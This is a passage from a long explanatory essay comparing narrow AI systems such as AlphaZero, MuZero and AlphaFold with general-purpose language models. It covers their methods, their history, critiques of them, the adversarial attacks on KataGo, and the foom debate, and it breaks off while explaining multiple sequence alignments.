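# Does AI progress come from narrow breakthroughs such as AlphaZero and AlphaFold, or from general-purpose systems?

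## What narrow and general mean, and what is in dispute

The best-known results in artificial intelligence (AI) come from two kinds of program. Some do a single job, such as playing Go or predicting the shape of a protein. Others, especially large language models, take on almost any task a user can describe. Researchers disagree about which kind of work moves the field forward. Some think AI advances when people work on well-chosen problems with clear measures of success and apply what they learn to the next problem. Others think it advances when people apply more data and computing power to general methods, and that single-purpose successes contribute little. Some researchers think the two approaches have merged.

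AlphaZero, one of a few systems that come up repeatedly in this debate, is a game-playing program from DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero started with no knowledge of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) or Go beyond their rules. Within 24 hours of training, it had surpassed the best humans at each game. It then played a hundred games against Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, and lost none.

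AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein from its sequence of amino acids, the small molecules that make up its chain. Biologists had spent decades measuring about 150,000 structures in the laboratory. DeepMind then used AlphaFold to predict about 200 million, nearly every known protein, according to *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, and his colleague John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

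A large language model learns from a very large collection of text to predict what comes next in a passage. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A user can ask the same model to translate a letter, find the fault in a program or explain a theorem, without anyone having to build a new system for each request.

### The vocabulary

All three are neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, weighs them, and passes on a result. The adjustable weights are the network's parameters, and large models have many billions of them. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the network's mistakes. Nobody specifies what the units should look for. In a network for images, the early layers come to respond to edges and simple shapes during training, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects (Bengio, Clare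 and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine the model in post-training, often by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that earned a reward. AlphaZero learned by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which the system plays against a copy of itself.

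A person or a program has to decide what earns the reward. A verifier is a program that checks whether an answer is right. For example, it can apply the rules of chess to determine who won, or check that each step of a formal proof follows. Protein structure prediction has no such automatic check, because researchers have to measure the protein to find out whether a prediction is right. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with an agreed way of scoring, that researchers use to compare their systems.

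Designers build and train a narrow, or specialised, system for one kind of task, while a general-purpose model is a single trained model that handles many. A targeted problem is a task with a clear measure of success that researchers choose in advance as their goal. Hassabis looks for problems that have a space of possibilities too large to search exhaustively, data or a simulator from which to learn the shape of that space, and a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. He also wants the answer to open up new research, which he thought protein structure would do.

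### Problem, method and system

"Narrow" and "general" can describe a problem, a learning method or a finished system, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between these meanings. A problem is narrow if it consists of one kind of task. A method is general if researchers can apply it to a new task with little redesign. A system is general if it can do many tasks with the same trained parameters.

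AlphaZero's training method is fairly general, but the programs it produced are narrow. Silver and colleagues reasonably call the algorithm general-purpose, because they used the same network design and nearly the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, changing little beyond how the program represents the board and how much it explores at random. But they trained a separate copy for each game, and the one that plays chess cannot play shogi or translate text. The method's generality is also limited because it relies on exact rules and an unambiguous result at the end of each game, and few problems outside games and formal mathematics have both.

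AlphaFold's method is narrow as well, because DeepMind designed the network and its training around proteins. *AI for Mathematics* (2026), a survey, describes the same style of work in mathematics as "problem-specific modeling", where every new task needs its own features and network design. Yet Bengio and colleagues list AlphaFold 3, a later version that also covers molecules such as DNA, under general-purpose AI. They reason that people can adapt models of this type to several tasks, such as finding where small molecules bind to a protein. Hassabis, by contrast, calls his laboratory's scientific models "highly specialized" in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026). Bengio and colleagues are counting uses within biology, while Hassabis is counting subjects, so they don't disagree about the facts. By the definitions above, AlphaFold is narrow.

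Language models are also hard to classify as narrow or general. They are general systems, but their post-training includes many specific tasks, including mathematics and programming problems for which a verifier supplies the reward. If such a model does well at mathematics, this may be due partly to broad pretraining and partly to thousands of narrow exercises that its developers chose.

The word "general" is also ambiguous, since it can mean able to do many things or able to learn them. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use this distinction to sort the rival definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. They want the field to aim for systems that quickly learn whatever tasks matter, and they argue that even humans are not general, since an ordinary computer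 program easily beats the best human chess player. Hassabis objected publicly that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, since a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time and memory. They replied that real brains don't have enough of either.

The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests. Both accept the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning algorithm is best for every problem, and Hassabis concedes in Hassabis and Manyika that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But the theorem concerns performance averaged over all possible problems, most of which have no learnable structure. It gives no reason to expect that a single system must do badly on the far smaller set of problems people care about, many of which share structure. How well a single system can do on those problems has to be tested empirically.

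### Chess as the fruit fly of AI

The idea that a narrow problem can serve a general science is about as old as the field. In 1965 the mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify spending expensive computer time on chess at a physics institute in Moscow. He replied that chess was the Drosophila of artificial intelligence, referring to the fruit fly from which geneticists learned much of what they know about heredity. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, adopted the phrase and defended the principle in a talk, *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (1989). He granted that elephants are more useful than fruit flies, but noted that a generation of flies takes two weeks to breed and thousands of them fit in a bottle. A model problem like chess is a targeted problem that researchers choose for what it will teach them. Protein structure is different, because biologists wanted the answers for their own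 sake.

Chess looked like a good model problem for AI research, as the fruit fly is for genetics. Claude Shannon, who in 1950 published the first article on programming a computer to play chess, noted that the game had exact rules and a definite goal, and was neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, the historian Nathan Ensmenger (2011) adds reasons that had little to do with the game's logic. Chess had prestige, a machine-readable notation, a large library of recorded games, and a rating system for measuring progress.

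Minimax won out over other methods. It is a form of tree search, which explores branches of possible moves before choosing one. The program lists its possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on to some depth. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches with a formula, for instance one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. Then it works backwards to the current move, assuming that White always picks the highest-scoring branch and Black the lowest. Shannon thought a program that examined every move this way would be slow and weak. He preferred one that looked only at promising moves, as people do.

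But brute-force minimax, unlike selective search, played better on every faster computer, with no new ideas required. After a minimax program won the first American computer championships in the early 1970s, researchers almost completely gave up the alternatives. This line of research ended with IBM's Deep Blue, which used 480 purpose-built chips to examine 200 million positions a second. It beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, and IBM took it apart soon afterwards.

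The next month, McCarthy (1997) criticised computer chess in *AI as Sport*, a review for the journal *Science*. He wrote that the field had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding Drosophila to race: "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". Early programs had discarded unpromising moves, and one Soviet program had rejected a move because it resembled another that had already failed. McCarthy argued that tournament programmers had dropped both techniques in favour of speed, and had never taught programs to divide a position into parts, which people do without effort. He suggested that on a board 32 squares wide, people would play almost as well as before, but programs could no longer search deeply.

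He objected to the prize but wanted to keep chess as a research problem. He proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, so that winning would depend on ideas. Ensmenger reaches a similar conclusion from the historical record. Computer chess produced hundreds of papers but little fundamental theory, which he blames more on minimax than on the game. The evidence is strong on what researchers abandoned but weaker on what they lost by abandoning it, since nobody knows whether selective search would have been worth another twenty years of work with the computers of the time.

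### From AlphaGo to reasoning models

Both McCarthy and the researchers whom Ensmenger cites hoped that Go would be a better game for AI research than chess, because it has far too many possible moves for brute force. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sae Dol, one of the strongest players in the world, in Seoul. It had learned first from human games and then by playing itself, and it used neural networks to pick out the few moves worth exploring. So Go did require a new method, but a different one from what McCarthy expected. He had thought that a program would have to divide the board into groups of stones, and nobody wrote such a procedure into AlphaGo. AlphaZero followed in 2017 and learned without human games. Hassabis dates the start of the AlphaFold project to the team's return from Seoul.

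Both sides gained evidence in 2020. OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that could attempt a new task from an instruction and a few examples, with no further training. Some months later, AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures accurately enough that experimental biologists found it useful. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers released reasoning models, which are language models trained with reinforcement learning to work through intermediate steps before answering. These models use more inference-time compute (computation at the moment of use) on harder questions.

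In 2025 a version of Google's Gemini called Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a reasoning system specialised for mathematics. Hassabis presents it as a mode of his company's general model that uses an approach inspired by AlphaGo. Both sides can cite the result as evidence, which suggests that a simple choice between narrow and general is too crude.

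### Three claims that run together

People who credit AI progress to narrow breakthroughs may be making any of three claims: that new methods come from work on targeted problems (the invention claim), that capability comes from specialised systems (the delivery claim), or that the whole field would have moved much more slowly without such work (the speed claim). Someone can hold one of these without holding the others. Hassabis traces much of modern AI back to AlphaGo, yet thinks the largest scientific breakthroughs will need general systems. Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialised systems but accept that hand-built domain knowledge loses its value as computing power grows. On their account, a protein system will need less and less built-in biology but will still perform better if it works only on proteins.

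Testing the invention claim would mean tracing methods from the problems where they arose to their current uses, and counting failures as well as successes. AlphaGo's successors are good evidence for the claim, while Deep Blue is poor evidence. The test would also need to check whether narrow systems borrowed ideas from general ones or the reverse. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis called AlphaFold a "specialized hybrid system" that uses many of the ideas found in general-purpose ones. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, came out of work on machine translation, itself a targeted problem.

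Testing the delivery claim requires comparing a specialised system with a general one on the same task, at about the same date, with the cost of each stated. AlphaFold is the usual example, and Goldfeder and colleagues treat it as the archetype. But when it beat other methods for predicting protein structure in 2020, no general-purpose model was a serious rival. Its success therefore shows how much a focused effort can achieve, but not that a general system would have fallen short, then or later.

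The speed claim is the hardest to test because it concerns a history that did not happen. The closest available evidence is cases where separate groups reached the same result by different routes, and dates that show how long it took for a method to be used outside the problem it was developed for. Hassabis said at Stanford that the only scientific surprise of the past fifteen years was how well transformers learned language from the internet alone, without having to act in a world or a simulation. He had expected games and simulated environments to matter more for that. His remark deserves some weight because it cuts against his own laboratory's early work on games, which he has perhaps the most reason to emphasize.

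Each claim also comes in different strengths. Targeted problems could be necessary, meaning the advance could not have happened without them; sufficient, meaning that solving enough of them produces general ability; or only helpful, meaning they made the advance more likely, sooner or cheaper. Deep Blue is hard to reconcile with sufficiency, since IBM fully met its target and very little followed from it. GPT-3 makes necessity doubtful, at least for competence with language, though a version of that claim could still be true because the transformer was originally developed for translation. The claim that targeted problems helped is easy to defend but tells us little without an estimate of how many years or how much computing power the narrow work saved, and whether the same people and money would have saved more elsewhere.

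## The case from games: how AlphaZero works and what it showed

AlphaZero is the main evidence for the view that work on games has produced methods with much wider uses. It has two parts, a neural network that judges positions and a tree search that looks ahead from them, and during training each improves the other. The conclusions people can fairly draw from its success depend on how much it learned and how much its designers built in.

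### How AlphaZero chooses a move

The network receives a position and produces two outputs. One is a probability for each possible move, a first guess at which moves are worth considering. The other, called the value, estimates how the game will end on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). A program plays far better if it looks ahead first than if it simply plays the most probable move.

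AlphaZero looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search. The name comes from older programs that judged a position by playing it out many times with random moves. AlphaZero uses the network's value instead. In training it runs 800 simulations before each move, and each simulation has three steps:

1. From the current position, the program follows moves already in its tree until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated.
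2. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds it to the tree.
3. The program goes back along the path, adds one to the visit count of every move on it, and updates each move's average value.

During the first step the program has to pick a move at every position on the way down. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 paper on AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo Zero, give the rule. The program takes the move with the highest score, where

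score = Q + c × P × √N_parent / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move. P is the probability the network gave the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and N_parent is the total number of times the search has tried any move from that position. The constant c sets the weight of exploration. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that have a high probability from the network but that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the search tries a move more often.

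Suppose c is 1.5 and the search has tried the moves from some position 35 times. Move A has an average value of 0.1, a probability of 0.6 and 30 visits, so its score is 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 5.92 / 31, or about 0.27. Move B has an average value of 0.2, a probability of 0.1 and 5 visits, so its score is 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.1 × 5.92 / 6, or about 0.35. The program therefore searches B next, although the network gave A a much higher probability. If B's average stayed at 0.2, the next six simulations would all go to B, and then A would have the higher score again. A move with a probability of 0.01 and no visits would score about 0.09, so the program would not search it yet. The search can therefore favour a move that the network initially rated lower, without spending time on every legal move.

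After the last simulation, the program plays the move it visited most often. In training it sometimes plays other moves, in proportion to how often it visited them, so that its games vary.

AlphaZero evaluates a move by averaging the values of all the positions it has examined after that move, whereas minimax uses only the score from the end of the best line of play. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network better because a network sometimes misjudges a position badly. Minimax passes the largest such error up to the current move, while errors tend to cancel in an average.

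### How it learns from its own games

AlphaZero begins with random parameters and plays against itself. For every position in a game, it stores the share of visits that the search gave to each move, written π, and the final result, written z, which is +1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities p come closer to π and its value v comes closer to z. The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is

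loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a small penalty on large parameters

The first term is the squared error of the value. If the network valued a position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the error is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term, the cross-entropy, measures how far the network's probabilities are from the search's. Suppose the network gave 0.6 to move A and 0.1 to move B, but the search visited A 300 times and B 500 times. The cross-entropy is then about 1.63. It would reach its minimum, 0.66, if the network's probabilities matched the shares of visits, 0.375 for A and 0.625 for B.

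The method works because the search usually finds better moves than the network's first guesses. Training the network to imitate the search therefore improves it, and the improved network makes the next search stronger.

AlphaGo Zero's training games show how it improved. After three hours it was capturing stones greedily, as human beginners do. After 19 hours it had learned the basics of which groups of stones will survive and how to gain territory, and by 70 hours it was playing balanced games with several fights at once. Human players learn early about ladders, simple chasing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training.

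### The results

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) gives fuller results than the previous year's preprint. The researchers used 5,000 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks, to play the training games, and 16 newer ones to adjust the network. Training took 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after 4 hours and Elmo, the champion shogi program, after 2. It overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sae Dol after 30 hours, compared with the 8 hours reported in the preprint.

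These times are short because thousands of chips worked at once. In chess, AlphaZero played about 44 million games against itself. A single chip would have needed about five years for the same work.

In the preprint, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish at one minute per move. For the 2018 paper, the two programs played 1,000 games with three hours each plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on the same number of processor cores as in its world championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, and still won when given a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. It also won 91% of its games against Elmo.

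That last comparison supports Shannon's preference for searching selectively, but it doesn't show that AlphaZero needed less computation. A neural network takes several orders of magnitude more computation to evaluate a position than a conventional chess formula does, and each program ran on hardware that suited it. The match also wasn't the contest with limited computation that McCarthy had wanted. AlphaZero brought new ideas, but it also used a great deal of computation, most of it before the match began.

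The evidence for generality is clearer. Earlier programs that could play many games were weak, and strong programs relied on years of work on a single game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning, describes AlphaZero as the first to show that a program could be both general and strong. The three games it played also differ more than they appear to. The rules of Go are the same all over the board, which suits the kind of network DeepMind used, while chess has pieces that move in different ways and pawns that only go forward.

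### What each version removed

AlphaZero was the third of four programs, each of which needed less from its designers than the one before.

| Program | Year | What it learned from | Game knowledge its designers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 2016 | Human games, then self-play | Rules, hand-designed features of positions, fast playouts |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | Self-play | Rules, symmetries of the board, search settings tuned for Go |
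| AlphaZero | 2017 | Self-play | Rules, layout of the board and moves |
| MuZero | 2019 | Self-play, or playing a video game | Legal moves in the current position, layout of the board |

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained AlphaGo's first network on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it could predict an expert's next move 57% of the time. They improved a copy of it through self-play and trained a separate network to predict the winner. The search combined this prediction with the result of a quick playout to the end of the game. The network that imitated people still worked better in the search than the stronger self-play copy, presumably because people consider a wider range of good moves.

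AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games, the hand-designed features and the playouts, and merged the two networks into one. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee, using 4 TPUs to that version's 48. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games for comparison. That network predicted professionals' moves more accurately, but within a day the self-taught one was the stronger player.

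Self-play accounts for only part of this jump. When the same researchers compared network designs, they found that a residual network, a type that came from image recognition rather than games, added more than 600 points on the Elo scale, the rating system that chess players use. Merging the two networks added about 600 more. Both gains are very large, since a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The search mattered even more. A larger version, trained for 40 days, had a rating of 5,185, but its network alone, playing its most probable move without search, had a rating of only 3,055, a little below the first published AlphaGo.

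AlphaZero then dropped most of what was specific to Go. A Go position stays equivalent if you rotate or reflect it, and AlphaGo Zero had used this to get eight training examples from each position. AlphaZero didn't, since this doesn't work in chess, and it still won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero. It also dropped search settings tuned to a single game. Its designers still chose how to represent the board and moves as grids of numbers, but that choice may not have mattered much. When a plain list of moves replaced the move grids, training in chess and shogi was slightly slower and the final strength was almost the same.

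The last step was to take the rules out of the search. AlphaZero's search had used them to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves, and recognise the end of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that uses a learned model for all three. One part of its network turns the board, or the screen of a video game, into a set of numbers called the hidden state. Another part takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any points the move earns. A third gives move probabilities and a value, as in AlphaZero. The tree search runs entirely on hidden states.

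MuZero's hidden states don't have to resemble real boards, because its training loss depends only on how accurately it predicts rewards, values and move probabilities over five moves at a time. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. The same algorithm set a new record on a standard collection of 57 Atari video games, outscoring the previous best program on 42 of them.

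The common summary that MuZero plays without knowing the rules is only partly true. It had to do without them only when looking ahead at possible moves. During training it still played real games, in which the rules determined what happened and who won, and in board games it still received the list of legal moves at each actual position.

### From games to general intelligence

Hassabis argues that a method able to find good moves among Go's roughly 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions can also search the enormous spaces of possibilities in science. In his 2026 retrospective, he lists several systems that he thinks descend from AlphaGo, including AlphaProof, which searches for mathematical proofs, and AlphaEvolve, which looks for better algorithms by rewriting computer code. He expects AGI to combine Gemini's model of the world with AlphaGo's search and planning, and to use specialised tools such as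 AlphaFold when needed.

AlphaProof uses AlphaZero's learning and search algorithms. AlphaFold, which Hassabis also traces to AlphaGo's match in Seoul, uses neither self-play nor tree search, so DeepMind carried over its confidence and its way of choosing problems more than its algorithm. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a mistake to professional commentators but later proved decisive. Hassabis calls the move a glimpse of original thinking, but says that true invention would mean coming up with a game as good as Go.

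Evidence that games produce useful methods also comes from outside DeepMind. Silver and colleagues point out that temporal-difference learning, one of the basic techniques of reinforcement learning, first appeared in a program for playing checkers, and that Monte Carlo tree search was invented for Go. Similar algorithms have since worked well in robotics, industrial control and online recommendations. This is good evidence that methods developed for games can work elsewhere, but weaker evidence that games are an especially good place to look for such methods, because nobody has counted the game-playing techniques that found no other use.

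*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes a much broader hypothesis, that perception, language, memory and social skill can all arise from the single goal of maximising reward. Researchers have usually treated these as separate abilities, each with its own goal. But a squirrel that wants to avoid hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels from stealing them. Similarly, an artificial agent that learned by trial and error to maximise reward in a rich enough environment might develop general intelligence.

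Before AlphaZero, Go researchers had studied openings, tactics, shape and endgames separately, and had great trouble combining them. AlphaZero received a reward only at the end of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it learned all of these skills as parts of one way of playing.

The Go example is a good one, but it covers only part of the hypothesis. AlphaZero acquired only board-game skills because it trained only on board games. Silver and colleagues would expect this, since they think breadth has to come from the environment. Most of the difficulty then lies in building a rich enough environment and finding an algorithm that can learn there in a reasonable time, and they don't offer a solution to either problem. A critic complained in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the claim was too vague to mean much and that the paper offered no specific evidence.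 That seems too harsh on the Go example but about right for the rest. Language models, meanwhile, acquired much of their breadth by predicting text. They don't refute the hypothesis, which is that reward is enough, not that it is the only way, but they do make it less urgent.

### Simulators and clear winners

The most common objection to the case from games is that few problems have a game's exact rules and clear result, or allow millions of quick attempts. A company deciding whether to launch a product has none of these advantages. Silver and colleagues acknowledged that AlphaGo Zero's approach applied most directly to games in which both players can see everything and one side's gain is the other's loss.

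MuZero answers part of the objection. Its learned model of Go was good enough that the program kept getting stronger when given up to 10 seconds per move, although it had taken only about a tenth of a second in training. But on Atari games, looking ahead helped only a little, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate. Schrittwieser and colleagues also left out games with hidden information, such as poker, and their model did not account for chance.

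Training MuZero also took a great deal of practice. Its best Atari results required 20 billion frames per game, which is more than ten years of continuous play. A computer can generate that much practice by running many copies of a video game at high speed, but this would be much harder with a robot or a hospital patient.

All four programs rely on a clear measure of success, which limits where the method can be used. Formal mathematics has such a measure, so AlphaProof could use the same approach. We can learn very little from success at Go about problems where the answer takes years to arrive or where people disagree about what a good answer would be.

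### What the designers built in

The AlphaGo Zero paper described its program as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018) disputes this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*. He divides what goes into any mind, natural or artificial, into built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing things, built-in knowledge, and experience, and argues that AlphaGo Zero had plenty of the first three. Its designers gave it tree search, the rules, the layout of the board and its symmetries, and convolutional layers, a network structure that recognises the same pattern wherever it appears on the board.

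Marcus compared AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier Atari program, which had no tree search and received only the screen, the score and the possible joystick moves. He suspected this simpler program would have failed at Go. If so, AlphaGo Zero owed its success partly to its extra structure, and the lesson for AI was to build in the right things rather than as little as possible.

The two sides mostly agree on the facts. Silver and colleagues listed the rules, the grid and the symmetries as domain knowledge in their own paper. The sides disagree about what would happen if DeepMind removed more of what was built in, which MuZero later partly tested. Marcus had expected that a program able to handle both Atari and board games would need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's existing programs. MuZero handled both with less built-in knowledge of board games than AlphaZero, but it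 kept tree search and convolution, the two pieces of structure that Marcus had singled out as vital. It is fair to call the result a draw, because the knowledge of particular games turned out to be dispensable, at least for these games, but the general machinery stayed.

Marcus's other argument has held up better. A person who knows chess can use some of that knowledge to learn shogi, play on a board of a different size, try to lose on purpose, or say whether a position is symmetrical. AlphaZero couldn't do any of this without retraining, and MuZero didn't change that. One possible reply is that such transfer matters less if a program can learn chess from nothing in nine hours. That is reasonable where a program can practice quickly, which usually requires a simulator.

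He also argued that if a small set of built-in machinery is enough for one category of task, it will probably be enough for similar tasks, but that we should be less confident as the tasks become less similar. This applies to any argument from a narrow success. AlphaZero's three games all have two players, no hidden information and no element of chance. Adding Atari games widened the category, but not enough to show general intelligence.

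### Practice and intelligence

The AI researcher François Chollet questioned whether skill at a game is evidence of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over some range of tasks. A fair measure has to account for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how different the new tasks were from the old ones. With unlimited practice or built-in knowledge, engineers can make a system that is very good at any number of tasks but has little or no ability to handle anything new.

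By Chollet's measure, AlphaZero's strength mostly reflects how much it practised. Someone who played ten games of chess a day for fifty years would play about 180,000 games, and AlphaZero played roughly 240 times as many.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper comparing definitions of AGI, warns that Chollet's definition may be too narrow. He tests it with the ARC-AGI benchmarks, sets of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorisation or brute force, and a high score might show only that a system is good at such puzzles. This is a fair worry about the benchmarks, but it doesn't answer the criticism of AlphaZero, which needed the practice however we test for intelligence.

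The amount of practice a program needs often doesn't matter. If you want the best move in a chess position, or a proof of a theorem, you probably don't care how many attempts the program made while it was learning. Programs can also learn from less practice. Schrittwieser and colleagues built a second version of MuZero that goes back over its old games with its latest network and learns from them again. It learned from about 39 days of play per game, which is a lot by human standards but only a hundredth of the roughly ten years the first version used. Its median score across the Atari games was still about seven times a human tester's.

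Chollet's argument is therefore strong against the view that solving enough games will add up to general intelligence. It is much weaker against the claim that games are a good place to invent methods, because a method can be useful elsewhere even if the program that first used it was not intelligent.

### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo gives some reason to doubt what all three objections so far accept, that these programs have mastered their games. It is a free Go program that learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and it is far stronger than any human in ordinary play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. That program gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the group as safe until it is too late to save it.

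Searching more positions doesn't reliably stop the attack. It could still beat KataGo when the program searched 10 million positions for each move, thousands of times as many as AlphaZero used in training. Other superhuman programs have the same weakness. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack and beat several of them without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer then added examples of such attacks to its training. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), this made KataGo harder to beat but still vulnerable. An updated attack won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. After KataGo was trained on examples of that attack too, another updated attack won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used a much larger search. People have no difficulty with these positions.

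One likely explanation is that self-play teaches a program only about the positions its own games reach. Neither copy of KataGo had reason to surround a ring, so neither learned to watch for it. This makes it harder to accept the suggestion in *Reward is enough* that winning alone gave AlphaZero a deeper understanding of each part of the game. KataGo's defenders could reply that no human champion has ever faced an opponent trained solely to exploit that champion's mistakes, and that many people might do badly in such a match. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why a superhuman player should miss something that ordinary players can see. The safest conclusion is that these programs are extremely strong on average but may not be in their worst games. Such lapses hardly matter in a board game, but they would be serious if someone used the same method to control a power station.

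### What AlphaGo Zero implied about general AI

AlphaGo Zero also revived an old argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson. They disagreed about "foom", the idea that a single AI system might improve so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson expected AI to advance gradually, as many companies built specialised components and accumulated knowledge of each field. Yudkowsky thought that a few improvements in basic design could matter far more.

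Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that AlphaGo Zero supported his side of the debate. It used none of the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries, yet it played better than they did. A single laboratory had built it with a simpler design than earlier programs, rather than combining components from many suppliers. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never threatening a professional to being far out of reach. He agreed that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI, but he thought events in Go should have looked different if AI progress were slow and depended on specialised knowledge of each field.

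Hanson was not persuaded, and replied that computer science had always had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He considered AlphaGo Zero an impressive addition, but saw no reason to think it was the last tool anyone would need. He argued that most real problems require complicated combinations of tools, and that the details of those systems matter more than the basic design. He thought the best evidence would come from how complicated broadly capable systems are, and at the time the human brain was arguably the only example.

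Hanson was right that one Go program could provide little evidence about systems that do many things. Language models have since provided the kind of evidence he asked for, and much of it favours Yudkowsky. They are fairly simple in design, and a single trained network can handle a much wider range of tasks than Hanson's view suggested. But they don't fit Yudkowsky's reading of AlphaGo Zero very well either, because they became general by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero improved by discarding what people knew about Go.

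## The case from science: how AlphaFold works and why it succeeded

AlphaZero could produce as much training data as it needed by playing against itself, but determining a protein's actual shape takes laboratory work. AlphaFold therefore had to learn as much as possible from a limited number of measurements, and DeepMind designed much of it around what biologists already knew. AlphaFold is the best-known success of targeted research in science, but it is less clear why it succeeded. The specialised design may have been essential, or there may have been enough data and computing power by 2020 for many other designs to work too.

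### Protein structure and the CASP test

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common types. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids from an organism's DNA, but measuring the shape of a single protein can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026) by Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's work on science.

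Before AlphaFold, researchers tried to predict protein shapes in two main ways. Some simulated the physical forces between atoms, but this took too much computation even for moderately large proteins. Others looked for clues in a protein's evolutionary history, such as the measured shapes of its relatives.

Since 1994, a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has compared these methods every two years. Entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have only just measured or are still measuring, and independent assessors score their predictions. Entrants submit before anyone publishes the answers, so they can't tune their programs to them, which makes CASP a better test than most benchmarks. The review *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes slow improvement from the mid-1990s to 2016, with the most difficult proteins still out of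 reach.

DeepMind entered CASP in 2018 with the system now known as AlphaFold 1, and won. CASP ranks groups by adding up how far above average their predictions were. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives AlphaFold 1's total as 52.8, compared with 36.6 for the next group. But Kohli writes that the system still wasn't accurate enough to be useful to scientists, and his team replaced the design almost completely for the next contest.

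### Clues from related sequences

Most proteins exist in slightly different versions in many species. Suppose two amino acids that touch in the folded protein have opposite charges. If a mutation reverses one charge, the two will repel each other, and the protein may stop working unless another mutation reverses the other. Over millions of years, positions that touch therefore tend to change together. A program can look for such changes by lining up many related sequences in a table, called a multiple sequence alignment. Two positions that keep changing together are probably close in the folded shape, even if they are far apart along the chain.

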